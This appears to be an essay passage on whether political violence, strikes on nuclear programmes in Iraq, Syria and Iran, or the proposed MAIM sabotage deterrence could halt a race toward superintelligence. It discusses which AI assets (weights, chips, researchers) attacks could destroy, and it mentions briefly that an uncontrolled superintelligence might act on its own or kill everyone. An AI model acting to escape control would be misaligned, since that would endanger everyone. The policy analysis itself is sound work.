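In 2006 Abrahms argued against what he called the prevailing view in his field. The political scientist Robert Pape had examined eleven suicide-bombing campaigns between 1980 and 2003 and linked six of them to significant policy changes by the target state. Abrahms objected that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted just three countries, and that Pape counted small gains as victories. For example, Pape credited Palestinian groups with Israel's limited withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167% during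 the period. The objection about small gains is strong if the goal was to end the occupation, but weaker if a partial withdrawal was worth having.

Abrahms accepts that terrorism is good at getting attention. Palestinian hijackings and the murder of eleven Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics helped put the Palestinian cause on the international agenda, and the United Nations later invited Yasser Arafat to speak. Abrahms left such gains out of his study because he wanted to know whether governments changed their policies.

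In *Violence, What is It Good for?*, Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023) acknowledge that most research finds riots ineffective, but cite a growing literature to the contrary. They argue that repeated waves of rioting wear down a government's resources and its will to resist, while protesters learn from each round how to withstand repression. If so, a study of one riot and the next election could miss the benefit. But the argument applies only where large crowds keep coming back and the government can end the riots by giving them what they want.

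Scientific American's *The Problem with Protesting Violence with Violence* opposes violent protest but concedes that violence helped to create the United States, end American slavery and defeat the Nazis. All three were achieved mainly by armies fighting wars. Commenters under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* added the Bolsheviks, who succeeded in taking power. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky had limited his claim mainly to states with functioning police, which Russia in 1917 did not have.

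### Whether the research is biased

Several objections apply to more than one of these studies, and they don't all do the same damage.

Abrahms's choice of cases is a serious problem. He used the State Department's list to avoid picking only famous victories, but groups that win usually stop fighting, so a list of groups still active after 2001 will miss many winners. The Irgun in British Palestine and the National Liberation Front in French Algeria both killed civilians, and the colonial power left in each case, which makes it hard to believe that such groups never succeed. The list also leaves out groups that the police had crushed or that had given up before 2001, such as West Germany's Red Army Faction. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than 7%, and Abrahms's finding that attacks on civilians never work is shakier than his finding that terrorism usually fails.

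One commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suspects publication bias, because "nobody wants to write the 'violent protests work' paper" and no reviewer wants to approve it. But Pape published his results in a leading journal, and Jones and Olken published evidence that killing autocrats promotes democracy. Findings that violent protest backfires can also meet social pressure. The political analyst David Shor caused a row when he shared Wasow's finding on Twitter during the George Floyd protests of 2020, according to *Why do so many want to believe that violent protest works better* (2025).

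Publication bias may be a bigger problem for the claim that peaceful protest works. Dickens tested this by adding an imaginary study that found no effect for each real one. The average gain from peaceful protest fell from about 1.6 percentage points of the vote to 0.8, and the result was barely statistically significant. He considers this a deliberately harsh test.

The same commenter also objected that successful violent movements can rewrite history or frighten people into calling them peaceful, so the record of violent groups will contain too many failures. This is a problem for Chenoweth and Stephan, who had to judge whether each campaign was mainly violent, and it could explain some of the gap between 53% and 26%. It affects the other studies much less. Whether an autocrat died can't be relabeled, and Jacobson and Royer counted attacks and abortions without having to judge which movements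 were peaceful.

The commenter also called the Weathermen, American radicals who bombed government buildings in the 1970s, a hidden success because some of them later got good university jobs. Another commenter replied that the group's aims matter more than its members' careers. The Weathermen wanted a communist revolution and did not bring one about.

### What applies to the AI race

Most of the campaigns in these studies made demands that one government could grant. Israel could leave Lebanon on its own, but the United States can't halt the development of superintelligence in China. As a rough illustration, if a campaign had to win independently in both countries, Chenoweth and Stephan's 53% success rate would fall to 28%, and Abrahms's 7% to about half a per cent. The real chances would not be independent, since either government would find it easier to stop if the other did, and the original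 rates come from campaigns with very different demands. But having to win in both countries makes the task harder for peaceful movements as well as violent ones.

Displacement would probably be more complete in AI than it was in abortion. A woman whose local clinic closed might have had to travel for hours to reach another, and some women could not make the trip. A business that loses its AI supplier can switch to another over the internet, and investors can move their money about as easily. The clinics' attackers could also think it worthwhile to prevent only some abortions, whereas a halt to AI development fails if even one capable developer continues.

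The assassination study's findings apply poorly to AI companies. An autocrat may be the main obstacle to a change that much of the country already wants, so his death can let it happen. An AI company can replace its chief executive much as a democracy replaces its leader, and Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies. This reasoning doesn't extend to states that kill another country's scientists, because they can keep up a campaign for years and combine it with sabotage or bombing.

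Wasow's result is more relevant, at least in the United States, where a treaty would need support from politicians who answer to voters. If violence made those voters care more about order than about the danger of AI, it would make the treaty harder to pass. American election results don't show how the Chinese government would respond.

The evidence for peaceful protest is also limited. The protests in Dickens's review were large, nationwide and American, and he points out that their aims can't have been far outside the political mainstream. He is unsure whether protests for a more radical demand would work as well. A worldwide ban on superintelligence might be such a demand. Even if American voters came to support it, their government would still have to persuade China's.

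## Attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran

A government with an air force and an intelligence service can destroy targets that no private attacker could reach, and it can strike them repeatedly. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Iran's programme has faced malware, assassinations and, since June 2025, open bombing by Israel and the United States. These attacks were preventive, meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it did not yet have, and the UN Security Council authorised none of them. They are the closest precedents, since no state is known to have bombed another's AI programme to stop it.

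A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, which sustains the chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power stations typically need 3 to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Most of the enrichment work is done at the lower levels, so a country that has reached 60% has little left to do to reach 90%.

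### Iraq: a visible reactor and a hidden programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. The reactor was close to starting up. Israel said Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, which Iraq denied. French technicians worked at the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had access to it.

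Many people regarded the raid on Osirak as a model of how to stop a country from building a bomb, because Iraq never built one. However, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on several new Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid and that the raid triggered one. That programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq "stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability".

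According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money for Iraq's nuclear programme, and by 1987 Iraq had begun work on turning nuclear material into a bomb. Other often-cited figures are larger, with staff growing from about 400 to 7,000 and spending from $400 million to $10 billion. The exact numbers are doubtful, but nobody seriously disputes that the programme grew a great deal.

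Iraq's nuclear programme also became much harder to detect. Osirak was a large building where many foreigners worked, while the new programme enriched uranium in places that inspectors did not visit. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* recounts that the programme's extent surprised UN inspectors when they entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

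Defenders of the raid say it delayed an Iraqi bomb, and some of Braut-Hegghammer's evidence supports them. Without Osirak, Iraq had to take a harder and slower technical route. If it had collected plutonium through the 1980s, the coalition that drove it out of Kuwait in 1991 might have faced a nuclear-armed Saddam. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, later thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making his job easier.

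This defence holds only if Osirak could have supplied the plutonium. Sceptics argue that the reactor was badly suited to making it, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried. If so, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to yield a bomb and pushed Saddam towards another method that nobody was monitoring.

Both sides can be partly right, because the raid lengthened Iraq's route to a bomb but also made Iraq put far more effort into building one. It is hard to say which effect was larger. Iraq spent most of the decade fighting Iran, then invaded Kuwait and provoked a second, much heavier bombing campaign before it had finished a bomb. The Modern War Institute's article suggests that Iraq might have succeeded if Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait. The absence of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 is therefore poor evidence that the 1981 raid worked.

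### Syria: one strike and no known successor

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. American intelligence officials later said it was a nearly complete reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, but it had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building before inspectors arrived.

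There is no good evidence that Syria ever tried again. It apparently could not have built its one reactor without North Korea, and after the project was exposed, supplying a second would have been much riskier for both countries. Syria also lacked Iraq's oil money. Israel did not publicly admit the strike until 2018, which made it easier for Bashar al-Assad to play down the attack and not retaliate.

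Luck probably helped too. Civil war broke out in 2011, and in 2014 the Islamic State group captured the area around the site. The strike can account for the first few years without a reactor, but after that Assad had more urgent problems than a nuclear programme.

*Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (Chellaney, 2025) argues that the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. Assad may still have wanted a bomb, but without a reactor or a supplier he did not have much of a programme. A German magazine alleged in 2015 that he had a secret underground nuclear site, but nobody has confirmed it.

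### Iran before 2025: malware and assassination

Iran was a much harder target than Iraq or Syria, because by the late 2000s it was building its own centrifuges and running thousands of them. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made Stuxnet, though neither has admitted it.

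Outside analysts estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within about a year. American officials told reporters that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising through 2010. Both claims can be true if Iran would otherwise have expanded faster. Either way, the effect was temporary, and within a few years Iran had about twice as many centrifuges as before the attack.

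Between 2010 and 2012, assassins also killed four Iranians connected to the nuclear programme. A fifth target, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived and later ran the country's atomic energy organisation. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the head of Iran's earlier weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for all five deaths. In June 2025 Israel openly killed more than a dozen scientists.

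David Albright, a former weapons inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, thinks the killings have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he told Reuters in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, carried by The Straits Times. When a physicist is killed, his understanding of why the last test failed may be lost even though his published equations remain. Nobody outside Iran can measure that loss. According to the IAEA and American intelligence, Iran had stopped developing a warhead in 2003.

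Iran's response to the campaign is easier to measure. A few days after Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and less inspection. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that Iran stopped applying the stricter inspection rules in February 2021, and that inspectors have had no access to its centrifuge workshops since. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%.

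The attacks probably sped up a dispute that was already getting worse. The United States had also provoked Iran by abandoning the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 and restoring sanctions, and Iran had been breaking the agreement's limits since 2019. Iran also escalates when nobody has attacked it. In November 2024 it responded to a critical IAEA resolution by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

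### June 2025 and the competing estimates of delay

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. According to the IAEA, the attacks damaged an unfinished reactor and seven declared facilities that held nuclear material.

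Albright's institute estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left those plants with "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). That is about 22 times the number of centrifuges that Stuxnet broke.

Officials disagreed widely about how much time this had bought.

| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
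|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | June 2025 | Years to rebuild key facilities |
| Israel's atomic energy commission | June 2025 | A delay of many years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| The Pentagon | July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
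| US intelligence, according to Reuters' sources | May 2026 | Nine to twelve months to build a bomb, up from three to six before the strikes |

Some of these people were answering different questions. Rebuilding Natanz and Fordow might well take years, but Iran would not need to rebuild them if it still had its uranium enriched to 60% and could install a modest number of centrifuges elsewhere. Politics matters too, because President Donald Trump had already announced that the strikes "obliterated" the programme, and his officials had little reason to contradict him.

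The May 2026 estimate is the most useful because it compares Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to build a bomb after deciding to, before and after the strikes. By that estimate, the strikes added three to nine months, or about six using the midpoint of each range. The absence of a known Iranian bomb by late November 2026, seventeen months after the strikes, does not show that the estimate was too low, because Iran may not have started building one.

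Diplomacy had once achieved about as much. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. The Obama administration estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. That estimate covers only the uranium, while the 2026 estimate covers a finished weapon, so the two are not strictly comparable. The agreement also kept inspectors in place who could detect violations.

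### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said a major aim was to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. But The Straits Times reported that after two months of war, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon. American forces had mostly attacked conventional military targets, although Israel hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant.

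Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the programme, was not surprised. As far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. Officials considered sending troops to seize it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the war had still reduced the danger, because an Iran without air defences would struggle to protect its sites if it rushed for a bomb. That is reasonable, but the lack of air defences helps only if another country detects the rush and is willing to bomb again.

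The war also caused a global energy crisis, because Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The two sides agreed a truce in April and signed a memorandum in June, but the United States then resumed its attacks, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on the strait (Infobae, *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas*, 2026). Fighting was still going on in late November.

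### What inspectors lost

Just before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and its inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms. Enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs. A year later the agency could not say how much uranium Iran had or where it was.

Iran may have expected the attack. As the strikes began, it told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials and promised to explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association. In March 2026 the agency estimated that slightly more than 200 kilograms of uranium were still at Isfahan, with more at Natanz. CNN reported in June that Iran had collapsed the tunnels leading to its uranium and mined the entrances, according to Radio Svoboda. This would make the uranium harder for American troops to seize, but would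 also delay Iran's own use of it.

The inspectors lost access in stages. The agency withdrew them for their safety in June 2025, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. But in September Iran agreed to a plan for their return, and by November they had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November 2025 the board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran cancelled the agreement the same day. When the war resumed in February, the agency stopped its inspections again. By the following November inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station.

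Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would not return to the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He also said the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran has other motives for keeping inspectors out, but the complaint has some merit, because the attackers could use an honest report on what survived to choose their next targets. A state that expects more strikes therefore has a reason to refuse inspections even if it has nothing new to hide.

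The attacks also failed to unite the major powers behind a common rule. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, but Russia and China, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against the referral.

### Whether Iran is rebuilding

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, said much the same about enrichment in written testimony earlier that year. The lack of repairs is the best evidence that the bombing worked. Within about a year, Iran had replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke, but it has left its bombed enrichment plants unrepaired for longer than that.

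Other observers have seen more activity. In February inspectors reported regular movement at the bombed enrichment sites that they could not explain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). In July ynet's *New satellite images* (Ron Crissy, 2026) reported that an analysis by Albright's institute had found Iran restoring Taleghan 2. Israel had bombed the site twice, and Iran had allegedly used it to develop advanced explosives. This finding need not contradict Grossi, because Taleghan 2 is not on the IAEA's list of declared nuclear facilities.

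The new construction is more worrying. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) identified the Pickaxe Mountain tunnel complex as a possible place to restart centrifuge production and enrichment. In November 2026 the institute described another underground site, which Iran had started in mid-December 2025 and was building unusually fast. Its purpose is unknown, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026), though the institute would not rule out a nuclear one. Iran also has good reason to put many kinds of military equipment underground during a war.

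### When states attack nuclear programmes

Political scientists have looked for patterns in a larger sample than these three countries. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities. He and Sarah Kreps had earlier built a data set of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including attacks that were only considered is sensible, because a list of actual bombings would leave out the targets that looked too dangerous to attack.

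*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. The estimate for earlier violent conflict was statistically significant at the 1% level. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate, which confirms the calculation but does not check how Fuhrmann and Kreps judged which plans were serious.

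These results explain why states attack, but not whether attacks work. They also show why the record may be a poor guide to a conflict between great powers, because the states that were bombed were mostly much weaker than their attackers. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and striking North Korea in 1994, but decided against it both times. Both countries later tested nuclear weapons.

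The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that the record does not show that air strikes always succeed. It adds that strikes may stop a programme for a while, but can drive an advanced one underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

### Why the effect lasted in Syria

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | One reactor | One reactor | Several enrichment plants, among 22 declared facilities |
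| Domestic know-how | Limited, but with a core of trained scientists | Apparently little | Extensive, including its own centrifuges |
| Outside supplier | France | North Korea | Largely unnecessary by 2010 |
| Known response | A larger, secret programme | No confirmed second attempt | Quick recovery from Stuxnet, then enrichment to 60%, and no visible repair of the plants bombed in 2025 |

Iraq and Syria each lost a single reactor built with foreign help, but Iraq started again in secret and Syria apparently did not, so the number of sites cannot be the whole explanation. Iraq had more money and more trained people, and Saddam was willing to commit both to the project for a decade. Outside suppliers matter most when a country cannot continue without them, and Iraqi scientists could still work on enrichment after Iraq lost Osirak, its French reactor.

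Iran's engineers could replace centrifuges because they had built the first ones themselves. But they could not quickly replace several plants and nearly 22,000 machines while Israeli and American aircraft were still overhead. This suggests that sustained force can hold back even a skilled country, though the delay lasts only as long as the attacker is willing to keep fighting.

Resolve is the hardest of these to observe, and people often infer it from what a country does afterwards, which makes the argument circular. Chellaney warned in June 2025 that Israel's war might make an Iranian bomb inevitable, but none has appeared so far. Nor does the bombing seem to have made Iran more willing to concede. American intelligence analysts concluded in July 2026 that continued strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action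 Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

### What an attacker could destroy in an AI programme

Some parts of an AI programme would be even harder to destroy than Iran's uranium. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive. An AI developer can keep copies of its weights in several countries, whereas Iran can't copy the 440 kilograms of uranium it has to hide. Developers also save their progress during long training runs, so if they lose a data centre, they can resume from the last save once they find enough chips elsewhere.

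Killing AI researchers would probably achieve less than killing nuclear scientists did in Iran. Albright's point about know-how also applies to AI, because training a frontier model takes much unwritten skill. But Israel's campaign killed perhaps twenty people in a small, secretive field, while the people who can advance frontier AI probably number at least in the thousands and are spread across competing companies.

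Chips are the best target because they are the hardest part to replace. At 2025 prices, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost around $3 billion. An American company that lost such a cluster could try to outbid other customers for replacements. A Chinese company would have a harder time, since American export controls limit what it can buy and Chinese factories cannot yet make up the shortfall. A strike on chips might delay a Chinese project for much longer than an American one.

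AI chips would be easier to replace after an attack than uranium centrifuges because they have many more uses. A country that loses its enrichment plants has hardly any other centrifuges to draw on. A government that lost its main training centre could rent chips abroad or take them over from commercial data centres, where they run search engines, hospital software and online shops. To prevent that, an attacker would have to destroy much of the computing capacity that an ordinary economy depends on.

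An attacker would also have to know where the work was happening. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see and sabotage each other's AI projects today, but they warn that this could change. Projects will be easier to hide if they come to need fewer chips, and an attack could also prompt states to hide them. After the attacks on Iraq and Iran, outsiders knew less about each country's nuclear programme than before.

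Even a delay as long as Iran's might not slow the race. The June 2025 strikes added about six months to Iran's path to a bomb, which is roughly how far the leading Chinese models trail the American ones. If China set the American companies back by that much, its own companies would draw level and keep working. Israel bombed Osirak to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and it is widely believed to have had its own at the time. Similarly, a state that bombs a rival's AI programme while continuing its own at best changes who is ahead.

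None of the three countries had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. Fuhrmann and Kreps may be right that fear of retaliation has rarely deterred attackers, but China and the United States could do far more harm to an attacker than Iraq, Syria or Iran could.

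## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed standoff in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set it out in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, when the paper came out. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

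MAIM would have to work between countries that have nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when they were bombed. Ideally, the threat of sabotage would be enough to deter a country, and no attack would be needed.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mainly as a description of incentives that already exist. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that they couldn't tell whether the MAIM paper was predicting this standoff or recommending it. One of the MAIM paper's authors replied under the article that the paper could have been clearer, and that he meant both. In his view, states can already cripple a rival's large AI projects and have reason to do so, and they should keep those projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

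The paper rejects voluntary moratoria because armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and without verification each side would expect the other to continue in secret. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, describes deterrence as a path towards an agreement, because a state that can detect and stop cheating has less to fear from signing. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with MIRI more about whether force or the ban has to come first than about whether force must back a ban.

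### Why a rival would feel threatened either way

Suppose an American company is about to build superintelligence. If the company keeps control of it, the United States might gain weapons that cancel out China's nuclear deterrent. If the company loses control, the superintelligence might kill everyone. China and Russia therefore have a reason to stop the project in both cases, and even America's allies have one in the second. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure these countries, because they could not enforce it afterwards and it would not prevent an accident.

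The argument also depends on a small lead becoming decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Sam Altman has talked about AI doing a decade of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress.

Critics doubt that anyone would get so far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country that fell behind could steal the leader's model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep its deterrent. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. The leading country would still have to test new discoveries and manufacture new weapons.

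The paper's author accepted part of this in his reply to Wildeford and Delaney. He wrote that a rival fears the gap between the two countries, so it would have less reason for sabotage if everyone were confident that the gap would stay small. MAIM therefore depends on states expecting a sudden jump. Slow progress would be good for peace, but it would also remove the motive to stop a race that could still end in a system nobody controls.

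Governments also have to believe in the danger, and so far they don't seem to. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese experts suggest that those experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI or to prepare attacks on its data centres. That is probably true, but such preparation is routine, and a president would have to decide whether to actually attack a nuclear power.

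### From espionage to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder. A state would start with espionage to find out what its rival is building. It could then sabotage the project covertly, so that training goes badly for no obvious reason. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks probably unnecessary. They call attacks on a rival's AI projects "maiming attacks". The last rung is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

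A state that expected such attacks might try to shield its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be impractical for now. No defence reliably stops the fastest missiles, and a frontier data centre is so large and gives off so much heat that building it underground would take years longer and cost far more. A bunker also would not stop hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have remarkably lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take money and time away from the race.

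The paper proposes several measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. States would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would avoid fortifying large data centres and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also learn to tell a data centre used to pursue superintelligence from one that runs chatbots, at first by spying and later through inspections, some by AI.

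### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and find that MAIM clearly fails four and may fail the other three. The table draws on their list and takes the rows on timing and stability from Mazarr and from Hendrycks and Khoja.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for superintelligence |
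| Warning | Missiles are visible in flight | Buildings and chips are visible, but a model's abilities may not be |
| Identifying the attacker | Usually easy | Often hard after a cyberattack |
| Timing | After the enemy attacks | Before the rival finishes |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
| What keeps the peace | Weapons that would survive a first strike | Data centres that would not |
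| Danger of losing control | Low, since warheads do nothing by themselves | Serious, since an advanced AI might act on its own |
| Shared understanding | Both superpowers knew the rules | No government has adopted any |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison unfair. They argue that it does not matter whether a state could retaliate after an attack, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They also say that the fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never find out who had sabotaged it.

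The proposal's claim about retaliation is right, but its point about attribution is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. The proposal also relies on early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. If covert sabotage looks like an ordinary failed training run, it delays the project but warns nobody. To warn the victim, the attacker has to reveal who did it and why, and then the victim can retaliate.

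The deepest difference is in the row on what keeps the peace. In the Cold War, neither side could gain by attacking first, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to retaliate. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of that arrangement, since it works only if attacking first is effective. Hidden submarines make nuclear war less likely, but under MAIM a data centre beyond an enemy's reach would be a provocation.

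### Detecting a bid for superintelligence

A state can't stop a project that it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too much on counting chips and data centres. A new algorithm could matter more than either and would be much harder to see. American policymakers from two administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them when it was released in January 2025, even though DeepSeek wanted everyone to know about it.

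Arnold also warns of the opposite mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and concludes that it is making a bid for superintelligence. Such false alarms could be common even with good intelligence gathering, because most large AI projects are not bids for superintelligence.

The following illustration uses made-up figures. Suppose that one large project in 50 is a bid for superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency detects 90% of the bids but wrongly flags 5% of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, the results would be:

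| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids for superintelligence | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other projects | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All projects | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are true. A government that attacked every flagged project would hit nearly three harmless projects for each real bid, and would still miss two bids.

The agency could wait for a second, independent and equally accurate warning before raising the alarm. About 87% of alarms would then be true, but the agency would miss 19% of bids instead of 10%. Real warnings are also rarely independent, since the same purchase of chips could mislead both analysts. The share of alarms that are true also depends heavily on how common bids are. If one project in ten were a bid, two thirds of alarms would be true even with a single warning.

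An escalation ladder makes false alarms less dangerous, because the first response to a suspicious project would be more spying rather than a missile. But escalating in steps takes time. Arnold thinks a breakthrough could come too fast for espionage to keep up, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a takeoff to superintelligence that lasts minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

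If they are wrong about the speed, a state that waits for proof may wait too long. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in an earlier critique that whoever reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block the attack. That gives a state a reason to strike early, when its evidence is weakest. Its rival can reason the same way and might strike even earlier to protect its own project. The three feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", according to Mazarr.

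Spying could also make matters worse. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, and the rival cannot tell which the spy came for. Arnold thinks China can monitor American companies more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, although Chinese developers reveal a good deal by publishing their models.

### Where to draw the line

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) assesses the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a state would respond. Nobody should be able to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to monitor it, and the state making the threat must be able to explain it clearly.

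Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, done by thousands of AI systems at once, as a red line. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a red line could be. It is also hard to tell when a country has crossed it. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can grow a little with each model, so no single step would seem worth a war. Strategists call advancing in such small steps "salami slicing".

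Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research rather than its use, creates other difficulties. A model that programs better is usually better at AI research too, so a state could not ban one ability and keep the other. Developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence agency would know less than they do. Developers also often find ways to make a model more capable after training.

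The paper says that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs a believable threat to get the inspections. A state could instead threaten something easier to see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but few governments would accept blackmail on that scale.

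Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the country's power grid. Laws also work despite vague words like "reasonable". States could start with a rough line and clarify it in talks.

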